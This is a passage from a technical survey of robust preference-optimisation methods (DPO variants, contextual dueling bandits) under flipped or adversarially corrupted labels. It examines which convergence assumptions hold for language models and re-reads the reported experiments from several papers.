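FA-DPO, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, is a method for preference labels whose chance of being flipped varies by example. It has to estimate both the flip rates and the preferences from the same labels, and it can separate the two only by assuming that the flip rate is a simple function of a few properties of the responses.

Weighting the labels can correct any bias that leaves both responses some chance of being preferred. To turn an observed 74% into a clean 90%, labels favouring the first response must count 3.2 times as much as labels favouring the second. In the earlier length-bias example, where 55% becomes 44%, labels favouring the shorter answer must count 1.6 times as much. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* proves that tuning the weights against clean labels recovers the clean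 optimum under idealised conditions.

Without clean labels, the practical method in that paper chooses weights that keep the model's choice between two answers stable when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. The recovery theorem does not cover this criterion. A model that always favours the longer answer would satisfy it perfectly, since rewording the prompt does not change either answer's length.

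Chen and colleagues address length bias by penalizing the policy by a fixed amount per token. If the answers in the 55-to-45 example differ by 100 tokens, a penalty of 0.0044 per token undoes the bias. If the shorter answer's clean share is 90% and the length difference is the same, these annotators reduce that share to 72%, and undoing the bias takes a penalty of 0.0125 per token. No single penalty corrects both comparisons, because these annotators' bias is not a fixed amount of reward per token.

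### Choosing comparisons online

Online, a learner can create its own coverage by choosing which responses to compare. In each round of a contextual dueling bandit, the learner receives a prompt and picks two responses, and a label indicates which one is better. Regret is the total clean reward the learner loses over all rounds by not always choosing the best response. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) studies this problem when an adversary can corrupt the labels.

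Optimism is a common way to choose responses. The learner keeps every reward function that fits the labels so far and tries a response that would be best under one of them. If the response is good, the learner loses little, and if it is bad, the new labels rule out some of the reward functions that favoured it. The learner therefore cannot settle on a poor response without ever comparing it with the alternatives.

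The policy stuck at −10 in the two-response example has that problem, because only about one in 11,000 of its pairs contains both answers. An optimistic learner would compare the two answers on purpose. By Hoeffding's inequality, 47 such comparisons are enough to identify the better answer with 95% confidence.

Suppose the adversary can reverse up to C of these labels and the learner knows C. The reversals move the observed share by at most C/n, so the learner widens its range of plausible preferences by that amount. It then needs 127 comparisons to identify the better answer when C = 10 and 677 when C = 100. After that it can always write the better answer, so the harm from the attack grows with C but not with the number of later rounds.

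If the learner had planned for 10 reversals and the adversary made 100, it could settle on the wrong answer after 127 comparisons and never check again. Algorithms for unknown C have to avoid this. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) proves a regret bound of order d√T + d^(3/2)C over T rounds when C is unknown, up to logarithmic factors. Its learner sees noisy rewards instead of preferences, and the expected reward is linear in d features.

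*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) explains that when the two terms are separate, the algorithm performs almost as well under small corruption as one designed for clean data. When the adversary corrupts a fixed share α of the T rounds, dividing the bound in *Contexts can be Cheap* by T gives an average loss of order d/√T + d^(3/2)α. As in the offline bounds, the second term doesn't shrink with more data. But it is proportional to α without any assumption that existing data cover the best policy, because the learner collects the data it needs.

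The dependence on d can still make such a bound uninformative. With 100 features and a million rounds, the first term is 0.1. If 1% of rounds are corrupted, the second term is 10, even though the largest possible loss per round might be 1.

### The computational price of a global guarantee

These regret bounds compare the learner with the best response overall, whereas the online theorems of Li and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues guarantee only a nearly stationary point. To get the stronger result, the bandit algorithms solve a harder problem in each round, because an optimistic learner must search for the response with the highest plausible reward. This search is easy with two responses, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of only ten tokens.

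Some methods reduce computation by relying on an ordinary regression routine. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) extends such a method to corrupted rewards. It refits on a doubling schedule, so a million rounds need only about 20 refits. The developer has to supply a limit on the number of corrupted rewards. The guarantee also assumes that the routine finds the best-fitting reward function at each refit, which nobody can generally ensure for a neural network.

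For online training, Chen and colleagues build optimism into the loss, which encourages the model to try responses it has not explored. Their offline method discourages such responses. They report that their error rates on corrupted data, offline and online, match the best known rates for clean data. But as shown earlier with the two populations, a fixed share of adversarial labels leaves an error that no method can remove. The match can therefore hold only if the effect of the corruption fades as the dataset grows.

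Using a loss also avoids the explicit search over responses, but the loss may again be hard to minimise. Offline, the pessimistic term is convex for a log-linear policy. Online, optimism reverses the term's sign and makes it concave, so the total loss may have poor local minima. A statistical theorem about the global minimum does not apply if the algorithm stops at one of these.

The table lists the main results, where ε is the rate of random flips and α is the share of corrupted records. It omits constants, logarithms and factors that grow with the range of rewards.

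| Result | Corruption | What the theorem bounds | Part that shrinks | Part that remains | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, DPO | Random flips | Predicted probability | Not analysed | 2ε × distance of P from 1/2 | Unlimited labels, freely chosen margins |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO | Random flips | Value gap | √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), plus an n^(−1/4) term if features barely vary | None | Known ε, log-linear policy, coverage of all policies |
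| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, rDPO | Attacker changes labels | Value gap | √(d/n) | √α | Log-linear policy, coverage of all policies |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, reward model | Attacker changes labels | Value gap | √(d/n) | √α with pessimism, or α/ξ under uniform coverage | Linear reward, coverage of the target policy or of every direction |
| Mandal and colleagues | Attacker changes labels and responses | Value gap | Small once n is large enough | Nearly α, √α or α^(1/4), depending on coverage | Linear rewards and transitions, known α |
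| Zhou and colleagues, SquareχPO | Huber contamination | Value gap | √(log N / n) | √α | Class contains the right policy, coverage of the target policy |
| Chen and colleagues | Noise added to each reward difference | Value gap with a length penalty | Matches clean-data rates | Cannot be zero for a fixed share of adversarial labels | Bradley-Terry model plus noise |
| *Contexts can be Cheap* | Adversary corrupts rewards, total C | Regret over T rounds | d/√T per round | d^(3/2)C/T per round | Linear rewards, learner observes rewards |

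## Which assumptions survive in a large language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The closed forms for the robust losses require only these probabilities, so they carry over to a real network, but the convergence theorems require much more.

Li and colleagues noted that the band formula needs well-defined likelihood ratios. A language model has them because a softmax never gives a token zero probability. The proof of Wu and colleagues' sorting theorem doesn't depend on how the model produced the K scores. A developer can therefore compute either robust loss exactly for a model of any size, but minimising it is difficult.

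| Assumption | Usual practice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finite response set | Fixed vocabulary and maximum length | Met |
| Fixed features, affine margins | Training changes the features | Broken |
| Bounded features | Bounded for each token, but the bound grows with length | Approximated |
| Bounded weights, with projection | No projection, but short runs with small steps | Approximated |
| Unbiased gradients on fixed data | Shuffled data, adaptive steps, clipped gradients | Approximated at best |
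| Unbiased gradients online | Score-function term often reduced or left out | Often broken |
| Constant step size | Warm-up followed by decay | Broken, but easy to repair |
| Average or random weights returned | Final weights kept | Broken |

The assumption of a finite response set is the least troublesome. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 500 tokens per response has about 10²³⁴⁹ possible responses, but the number of responses doesn't appear in either paper's constants. The proofs use finiteness only to differentiate a sum term by term.

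### Training only the last layer

Wu, Liu and colleagues defend the log-linear assumption by pointing to the practice of freezing the network and training only its final layer. They add that layer normalisation and softmax keep the features bounded. In their last-layer experiments, they describe the trainable score as linear in the weights.

The logits, which are the raw scores for each possible next token, are linear in the last layer's weights. To turn them into probabilities, the model divides by a normalising sum at every position. Two responses to the same prompt share this sum at their first token, so it cancels from the margin. Once their wording differs, each token follows different text, so the sums differ and no longer cancel. The margin is therefore affine in the last layer's weights only when the two responses are identical except for their final token.

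Suppose that a weight w raises the logit of the word "toxin" at one position in response A and affects nothing else. The reference policy gives the word a 50% chance there, and β is 1. The margin in favour of A is then log(2σ(w)). If the label favours the other response, the DPO loss is log(1 + 2σ(w)), which is 0.693 at w = 0, 1.016 at w = 2 and 1.087 at w = 4. The middle value is above the average of the other two, 0.890, so the loss is not convex. Wu and colleagues' offline guarantee of a global optimum therefore does not hold even for last-layer training, and training deeper layers adds nonlinearity.

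The bound on the features can also be very large in a language model. In a network, the gradient of a response's log-probability takes the place of the features, and this gradient is a sum over tokens. If each token contributes a vector of length at most 1, a response of 500 tokens can have a gradient of length 500. With B = 500 and D = 1, Li and colleagues' weak-convexity constant for the penalty rises from 20 to 504 million. In responses that the model samples itself, the token gradients average zero given the preceding text, so they partly cancel. The typical length of their sum then grows like the square root of the number of tokens, which gives about 22 for 500 tokens, but the proof uses the worst-case length.

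### Weak convexity with enormous constants

For many current networks, the loss is still weakly convex on a bounded set of weights. If every operation in the network is smooth, the second derivatives of the loss are bounded on that set, which limits how sharply the loss can curve downwards. As in the log-linear case, the corners the adversary creates in the loss all point downwards, so the loss stays weakly convex both offline and online.

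Some architectures violate weak convexity. The older ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero. If a margin equals max(0, θ), the DPO loss is flat at 0.693 for negative θ and then starts to fall with a slope of −1/2. That corner points upwards, so no value of κ is large enough. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, violate the assumption more severely. The loss can jump when a small change in the weights switches a token to another subnetwork, whereas weakly convex functions are continuous.

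For smooth networks, the problem is that κ can be very large. In a toy case, the margin is the product of 30 weights, each between 0 and 2, as in a chain of 30 very simple layers. When all the weights are 2 and the label contradicts the model, raising one weight while lowering another gives the loss a downward curvature of 2²⁸, or about 270 million. κ has to be at least this large because it is a uniform constant that covers all allowed weights, including those no sensible training run would reach. The required number of steps grows in proportion to κ and to the squared size of the gradients, so the resulting guarantee would be useless.

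Wu, Liu and colleagues met a similar problem without leaving the log-linear class. They could derive a smoothness constant from their assumptions, but it was too large for a meaningful global rate, so they assumed a smaller one. Their result is very demanding about that constant. If L limits how sharply the objective curves and μ is the least it curves, their bound multiplies the remaining gap at every step by

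(L/μ) × (1 − 2ημ + η²L²).

This factor can be below 1 for some step size η only if L/μ is below about 1.62, which requires the objective to curve almost equally in every direction. A standard proof that tracks the distance to an optimum inside the permitted set would avoid this restriction, but the rate would still be slow when L is large.

### Convergence without a rate

A different theory, which applies to tame functions, covers networks that are not weakly convex. Roughly, a function is tame if it is built from a finite number of ordinary operations and cannot oscillate infinitely often in a bounded region. For example, sin(1/u) is not tame because it oscillates infinitely often near zero. Functions built from sums, products, exponentials, logarithms and maxima are tame, including ReLU networks and the robust losses.

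Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Subgradient Method Converges on Tame Functions*, proved that every point the weights keep returning to in the long run is stationary. The proof assumes that the function has no jumps or infinitely steep slopes, the weights stay bounded, and the noise is controlled. The step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Step sizes proportional to 1/t at step t satisfy this, but constant ones do not.

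This result concerns the sequence of weights that training produces, whereas Wu and colleagues' online theorem concerns one set of weights chosen at random. But it gives no convergence rate, so it implies nothing about a run of any fixed length. Stationarity is also a weak guarantee here, because in the ReLU example every negative θ is stationary even though the model there has learned nothing from the label.

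### Steps, projection and the returned weights

Developers rarely project the weights back into a permitted set, but their training runs are short enough to limit how far the weights can move. The Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the step size at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. With 8 billion weights, a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1,000 steps, the total distance is at most about 45. Projection has no effect on a run that never reaches the edge of the permitted set, so omitting it does little harm.

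Adam is a bigger problem for the assumption of unbiased gradients. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so the average update generally points in a different direction from the gradient. Clipping, which shortens gradients above a chosen length, can reverse the average direction. For example, if nine records in ten have a gradient of 1 and the tenth has −19, the average is −1. If the algorithm draws one record at a time and clips each gradient to length 1, the average becomes 0.8. A rare but important kind of comparison could lose its influence this way. Other theorems cover some adaptive and clipped methods, but those of Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues do not.

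A decaying step size is easier to accommodate, because the convergence proof still works if the algorithm picks its output at random from the weights reached during training, with probabilities proportional to the step sizes. But if the steps decay linearly to zero, weights from the last tenth of training have only a 1% chance of being picked, so the guarantee applies almost entirely to weights that developers discard. Averaging the weights instead would again require convexity.

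### The linear approximation

The best argument for applying the theorems anyway is that fine-tuning may barely move the weights. Near the reference policy, a first-order approximation gives

log π_θ(y | x) ≈ log π_ref(y | x) + (θ − θ_ref) · ∇log π_ref(y | x).

If we treat the gradient on the right as a fixed feature vector, the margin becomes affine in θ, as in the log-linear theory. Researchers call this the kernel regime because training then depends only on the inner products between such gradients.

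The linear approximation is more accurate when the change is spread over many tokens. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the log-probabilities of the two responses to move apart by 10. Suppose the whole change falls on the preferred response, which has 500 tokens, each with a 50% chance under the reference policy. Under the linear formula, raising every token's logit by 0.04 produces a change of 10, and the exact change is 9.9. If one token had to account for the whole change, the formula would fail, because the log-probability of a 50% token can rise by at most 0.69. The approximation is therefore more plausible for a gradual change of style in long answers than for a refusal, where the first few words decide the outcome. It also requires changes inside the network to be small.

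*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that fine-tuning can follow kernel dynamics. In 14 language tasks, training often did so when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. But those were classification tasks, and a model that can already nearly predict the missing word has less to change than one learning new preferences.

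Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's weight matrices and adds a correction BA to each, where B and A are thin matrices. Even if the margin is linear in the correction, it isn't linear in B and A. If B and A are single numbers b and a, for example, the margin is ab. At a = b = 0 the gradient of the DPO loss is zero, but the loss falls if a and b increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. This is a saddle point, so the loss isn't convex. LoRA normally starts with only one factor at zero, which lets training move away from the saddle point.

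In *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024) showed that this nonconvexity can be harmless. In the linear regime, with N training examples, a rank of order √N removes the bad local minima. For 10,000 comparisons, that means a rank of 100 or more, whereas developers often choose between 8 and 64. A rank this high is sufficient but may not be necessary. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) went beyond the linear regime in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails Loudly*. Under curvature assumptions on the loss, they showed that training reaches either a global minimum, where the correction is small and low-rank, or a distinctly different solution, where the correction is large and high-rank. They argue that starting near zero and using weight decay make the first outcome more likely. Both results assume fixed data, so they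 could help the offline theorem hold despite this nonconvexity, but they don't address the nonconvexity from online sampling.

Wu, Liu and colleagues warn against treating their LoRA experiments as direct instances of their log-linear theory. Their best win rate with Llama 3 was 34% using LoRA and 13% using last-layer training, although the evaluation sets may differ. If the gap is real, it helped to change the features, which the theory does not allow.

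### What online training follows without the score-function term

In online training, an unbiased gradient needs the score-function term, which accounts for how the weights change the sampled responses. Ding and colleagues tested three versions of SAIL. One takes its responses from the dataset, so it has no such term. The other two include the term but draw only a minority of their training examples from the current model. They worked best when that share was 30% and the term was multiplied by 0.2 or 0.3. When the model also supplied its own labels, multipliers above 0.4 could make training unstable.

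Noise is a plausible reason. At the reference policy every pair has a loss of log 2, so the true score-function term is zero, but its estimate from a single pair is log 2 (about 0.69) times the sum of the two responses' log-probability gradients. The ordinary DPO part is β/2 times the difference of those gradients. For two independent samples, the sum and the difference have the same typical length, so at β = 0.1 the noise is about 14 times as large as the ordinary part. Subtracting log 2 from the loss before multiplying would remove this initial noise without changing the average, but neither Li and colleagues' estimator nor Wu and colleagues' does this.

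Reducing the term changes where training converges. In the two-response example with unanimous labels and β = 1, training with the exact gradient converges to a model that writes the better response 77% of the time. Multiplying the term by 0.3 raises this to 87%.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the term encourages diverse responses and therefore exploration. In the example, this is true only while the model favours the better response. If it favours the worse one, pairs containing both responses have a high loss, so the term makes those pairs rarer.

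The sampling settings can introduce another bias, because the theorems assume that responses come from the policy itself. Ding and colleagues used the settings that each model's provider recommends, and such settings often include a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, if there are two possible single-token responses and the model gives one a 73% chance, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces that response 88% of the time.

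Wu and colleagues include the full score-function term in their online algorithm. Their experimental appendix lists the models, data, hardware and prompts, but doesn't name the optimiser or mention projection or the score-function term. The paper links to its code, but its text doesn't establish which update produced the online results. Wu, Liu and colleagues' algorithm, as written, omits the score-function term because it differentiates the loss on responses it has already sampled, although their theorem assumes unbiased gradients of the full objective.

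Without the term, training targets a model that has the lowest loss on the data it generates itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a point performatively stable. It distinguishes this from a performative optimum, which has the lowest loss once the model's effect on the data is included. For a log-linear policy, the loss on any fixed data is convex. So if the update without the term converges, the resulting policy is a global minimum of the loss on its own data, though it may not be a stationary point of SAIL's objective.

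This can be an advantage. Suppose ρ is zero and some permitted policy reproduces every observed preference exactly. On any fixed data, the log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones, and a log-linear policy gives every pair some chance of appearing. Every performatively stable policy must therefore match the observed preferences on every pair. The exact gradient moves away from such a policy, as in the earlier example where it lowered a correct 73% to 69%.

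The shortened update, which leaves out the score-function term, also avoids the food-safety failure in the two-weight example, where exact-gradient training ended with a model that almost never wrote the careful answer. If we start from the same reference policy with ρ = 0.05, the margin for the careful answer first falls to about −1 and then recovers. The weights slowly approach θ₁ = 1.73 and θ₂ = 8.67, where the model writes the better answer 85% of the time on both kinds of prompt.

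But the online convergence theorems don't cover this update, which is generally not the gradient of any function when there is more than one weight. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly refitting a model to the data it produces converges to a unique stable point under one main condition. How much the data shift when the model changes, multiplied by how strongly the gradient depends on the data, must be smaller than the curvature of the loss. In the two-response example with θ between −1 and 1, the product is about 0.13 and the curvature can be as low as 0.08, so the condition fails. Refitting still settles after one round, because the best θ is the same for any data that include mixed pairs. The theorem also requires a smooth loss, which excludes the band's corner at a margin of zero.

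### When the preferred response becomes less likely

A preference loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

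One DPO step moves the weights in the direction s_w − s_l, where s_w and s_l are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. To first order, the winner's log-probability changes in proportion to

s_w · (s_w − s_l).

This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the losing response's gradient is longer. The margin still grows because its change is proportional to the squared length of s_w − s_l.

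The same thing can happen in a log-linear policy that meets every assumption of the offline theorem. Suppose there are three answers about the rice, one with no warning, one with a short warning and one with a long, alarming warning. Their only feature is the strength of the warning, with values 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy's weight is zero, so it gives each answer a probability of one third. The dataset compares only the two answers with warnings, and everyone prefers the short one.

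Training reduces the alarming answer's probability by lowering the weight θ. At θ = −1, the probability of the short warning has fallen from 33% to 24%, and the probability of the answer with no warning has risen to 67%. If θ must stay between −5 and 5 and β is 1, the DPO loss is lowest at θ = −5, where the model gives no warning 99.3% of the time.

With Wu and colleagues' ball at ρ = 0.2, θ stops earlier, at −1.39, but the answer with no warning still has a probability of 76%. With β = 0.1 and a wide enough range for θ, the same robust loss is lowest at θ = −13.9, where the preferred answer has a probability of about one in a million. Online training would at least generate the answer with no warning and let annotators compare it with the short one.

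## What the experiments measured

To measure how well a method handles corrupted labels, researchers need to know which preferences are clean. Most treat an existing dataset or a reward model as correct, corrupt the training labels, and test the trained model on the original labels. These experiments compare what different methods learn. They rarely test the convergence theorems, which concern how close training comes to a global minimum or a stationary point of the robust loss. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report that distance.

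### A robust policy with the reference policy's loss

Li and colleagues built a test small enough to compute every loss exactly. Each prompt has 12 fixed candidate responses, and the policy is log-linear, as their theorem requires, with 7 weights. They took the candidates and the reference probabilities from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, which they did not train. The clean preferences come from a synthetic reward, and the observed preferences include the bias towards redundant responses described earlier, limited to 0.05, 0.075 or 0.10. For each limit, they trained the policy with and without the robustness penalty on the same 10 random seeds, with β = 0.1.

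The table gives the averages when the limit and ρ are both 0.075. The penalty R is the average size of the log-ratio margin before multiplication by β. The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the reference policy's margins, which are all zero and so make its loss log 2 under any preferences.

| Policy | Clean loss | R | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal training | 0.6923 | 0.4928 | 0.6960 |
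| Robust training | 0.6931 | 0.0025 | 0.6932 |
| KL penalty instead | 0.6930 | 0.0385 | 0.6933 |
| Reference, untrained | 0.6931 | 0 | 0.6931 |

Robust training cut R by a factor of about 200, to 0.0025. At that value, training typically changed the relative odds of two responses by 0.25%, compared with 64% for nominal training. But the robustly trained policy had the same clean loss as the untrained policy, and its worst-case loss was no better.

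A return to the reference is the more likely explanation for these numbers, because a KL penalty gives nearly the same result. A policy that always wrote the same response would also produce similar numbers, as in the earlier two-response example. The preferences in this test are also weak. From the nominal policy's loss and average margin, we estimate that the labels favour its choices by only about 2 or 3 percentage points, weighting each pair by its margin. The band allows the adversary 7.5 points, so the penalty outweighs anything the policy could gain by fitting the labels.

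To the reported precision, the planted bias towards redundant responses did not change the nominal policy's loss. The policy's worst-case loss exceeds the clean loss by 0.0037, and the adversary's contribution, ρβR = 0.075 × 0.1 × 0.4928 ≈ 0.0037, accounts for all of that difference.

Li and colleagues interpret the result as a tradeoff in which the robust policy fits the clean preferences slightly less well but is much less sensitive to errors in them. To support this, they gradually shift the test preferences from the clean ones to the worst case, and the robust policy begins to outperform the nominal one 23% of the way through the shift. The untrained policy would begin to outperform the nominal one at about the same point. They also find that the robust policy does better when both are tested against the adversary chosen for the nominal policy, but the untrained policy's loss is log 2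 against that adversary too.

The results agree with Li and colleagues' decomposition theorem, and the worst-case loss fell on all 10 seeds at all three limits. But the experiment gives no evidence that robust training is better at learning clean preferences from biased labels, since the nominal policy had the lower clean loss. They acknowledge that a tuned KL penalty does about as well here, but argue that their penalty differs because it comes from the worst-case objective and controls sensitivity directly.

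### Corrupted rankings on a fixed dataset

Wu and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt. They corrupted a share of the training rankings, either by swapping the closest neighbours (near-tie) or by promoting a lower-ranked response to first place (top-rank). They then used Kendall's τ to compare each model's ranking of held-out responses with the original ranking. With four responses and no ties, τ is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one, so a τ of 0.362 means the model orders 68% of pairs correctly.

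| Model | Corrupted rankings | Pairwise DPO | Nominal ranking loss | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | None | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| 0.6B | Near-tie, 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| 0.6B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| 0.6B | Top-rank, 100% | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B | None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
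| 8B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 8B | Near-tie, 100% | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 8B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 8B | Top-rank, 100% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With a radius of ρ = 0.05, the robust loss performs better than the nominal ranking loss in all eight corrupted rows and worse in both clean ones. Doubling the radius to ρ = 0.10 makes it perform worse than the nominal loss in nine of the ten rows, including four of the five with the smaller model.

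Six of the eight gains lie between 0.005 and 0.018. The other two, 0.035 and 0.043, occur under complete top-rank corruption. In a separate sweep over ρ that Wu and colleagues ran on clean labels with the 0.6B model, ρ = 0.10 scores 0.261, but the same setting scores 0.284 in the table. This difference of 0.023 is larger than any of the six smaller gains.

The researchers report using eight consumer graphics cards for about an hour per model, but they don't give the number of seeds or the size of the test set. In the sweeps, every reported rate of picking the best response is a multiple of 1/300, which suggests 300 test prompts. With that many prompts, sampling alone would give each τ a standard error of nearly 0.03. Comparisons between methods are probably somewhat more precise, because the methods all rank the same responses.

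The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two older models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Across all four models, ρ = 0.05 does better than the nominal loss in all 14 corrupted conditions and worse in all four clean ones. A pattern this regular would be unlikely if ρ = 0.05 had no effect, even though the conditions share test prompts. With clean labels, ρ = 0.05 seems to reduce performance only slightly. On RewardBench, an outside test of how well models distinguish good responses from bad ones, the 8B model averages 62.0 with either loss, and the 0.6B model averages 61.2 with the nominal loss and 62.6 with ρ = 0.05.

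The worst-case guarantee can't explain these gains, because the ball around a corrupted ranking contains the clean one only when ρ = 1. At that radius the loss no longer depends on the label, and in the sweep with 40% near-tie corruption τ falls to −0.053, about what random ordering would give. More plausibly, a small ρ keeps the model from fitting wrong rankings too confidently. Wu and colleagues describe the method as a conservative regulariser.

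For the 8B model, learning from whole rankings instead of pairs mattered more than the adversary. The nominal ranking loss beat pairwise DPO in all five rows, by between 0.019 and 0.064. Wu and colleagues also tested two pairwise methods whose adversaries reweight the dataset: KLDPO and the total-variation method of Mandal and colleagues. Both beat pairwise DPO on the 8B model with clean labels and with near-ties. With every top rank corrupted, KLDPO fell to −0.016 and the total-variation method to −0.056, both below pairwise DPO's 0.039. Reweighting towards high losses gives extra weight to wrong labels that contradict the model.

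### Online training with a reward model as annotator

In Wu and colleagues' online experiments, the model writes two or four responses to each prompt, and a frozen reward model with 7 billion parameters ranks them. The researchers add no errors to these rankings and have no clean labels to compare them with, so they cannot measure how much corruption there was or how much of it the robust loss overcame. They evaluate the results with the same reward model that supplied the labels and with GPT-4 as an outside judge.

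The next table gives their results for lists of four. The first percentage is how often the reward model scores the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's. The second is how often GPT-4 picks the trained model's answer over the one marked as chosen in the dataset.

| Model | ρ | Preferred by the reward model | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0 | 61.7% | 5.9% |
| 0.6B | 0.02 | 64.1% | 10.5% |
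| 0.6B | 0.05 | 61.7% | 9.4% |
| 8B | 0 | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| 8B | 0.02 | 65.2% | 24.2% |
| 8B | 0.05 | 71.9% | 28.9% |
| 8B | 0.10 | 68.4% | 25.8% |

Without the adversary, lists of four did no better than pairs when GPT-4 judged them. Pairs reached 7.8% on the small model and 25.0% on the large one. Wu and colleagues conclude that longer lists carry more information but also more ranking errors, and that the robust loss makes them usable. The best radius for each model supports this reading. But a well-chosen radius also improved the results for pairs, to 10.2% and 27.7%, so the benefit isn't specific to long lists.

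The differences are again close to what chance could produce. If the test set had 256 prompts, which would fit the percentages, the 8B model won 74 of GPT-4's comparisons at its best radius instead of 61, and the 0.6B model won 27 instead of 15. Both differences are less than two standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. The best radius also differs between the models, and choosing it after seeing the results exaggerates the gain.

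A higher score from the reward model shows that training followed the observed preferences. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence that the improvement carries over to another judge, although GPT-4 also makes errors. Neither measure tests the online theorem's stationarity guarantee.

### Flips and reversals in pairwise training

Xu and colleagues test FA-DPO, which estimates a flip rate for each comparison, under conditions close to those of their own theorem. They use HH Golden, a dialogue dataset, and UltraFeedback without the pairs that have similar scores. A logistic model assigns each comparison a flip probability from features such as length, and they reverse the label only if that probability is at least 0.8. They tune this logistic model so that they reverse 10% to 40% of the labels. The effective flip rate is therefore 1 on some comparisons and 0 on the others.

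The table shows how often each trained model's implicit score is higher for the better response in clean UltraFeedback pairs. The last column gives the trained Llama model's win rate against the same model before preference training, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Method | Pythia-1B, no flips | Pythia-1B, 20% | Pythia-1B, 40% | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | Llama win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 65.0% | 56.1% |
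| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 66.6% | 50.3% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 78.9% | 68.5% |

The flips barely affect FA-DPO, while every other method loses most of its advantage over guessing on the small model. However, the experiment's design favours FA-DPO, because the planted flips come from a logistic function of length and other features, and FA-DPO estimates flips with a logistic function of length. Xu and colleagues made the estimation harder by withholding the other features from the method. The result is good evidence that a roughly correct model of the errors helps a lot, but it does not show how often a developer would have one.

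The same experiment is also an outside test of the older losses. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues found rDPO more robust than label smoothing when flips were random. Here the flips violate rDPO's assumption of a uniform rate, and at a 40% flip rate it does worse than chance on the small model. This is expected from its formula, because the correction strengthens any preference that the flips have reversed.

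Liang and colleagues report that ROPO's advantage over its competitors grows with the noise rate, both under random flips and under four practical kinds of noise. The advantage does not grow steadily with the noise rate under Xu and colleagues' flips. With the small model on UltraFeedback, ROPO is more accurate than DPO by 2.5 points with no flips, 0.3 points with 20% of labels flipped, and 2.2 points with 40% flipped.

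Accuracy on labelled pairs also poorly predicts the quality of the text a model writes. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, the small model trained by DPO ranks 52% of pairs correctly, but its answers still beat the starting model's in 64% of comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3. With 20% reversed, its accuracy is higher, at 59%, but its win rate is lower, at 56%. On HH Golden, reversing 10% of the labels lowers DPO's accuracy only from 99% to 94%, but lowers its win rate from 87% to 34%.

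Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO, whose band is widest when annotators are evenly split, on a 3-billion-parameter model. They took a reward model's preference probabilities as clean and mixed each one with its opposite, giving the opposite a weight of α. An α of 0.3 weakens a clean 90% preference to 66%, and an α of 0.6 lowers it to 42%, so the labels favour the worse response.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
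|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The entries measure how often the clean reward model prefers the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen one. At α = 0.3, both DPO and Dr. DPO beat DPO-PRO at every radius Kim and colleagues tried, although they write that DPO-PRO wins on the reward-model metrics at every noise level. DPO-PRO has its clearest advantage at α = 0.6, where a method can do well just by learning less from misleading labels. Without the starting model's win rate, we cannot tell whether any method did better than no preference training.

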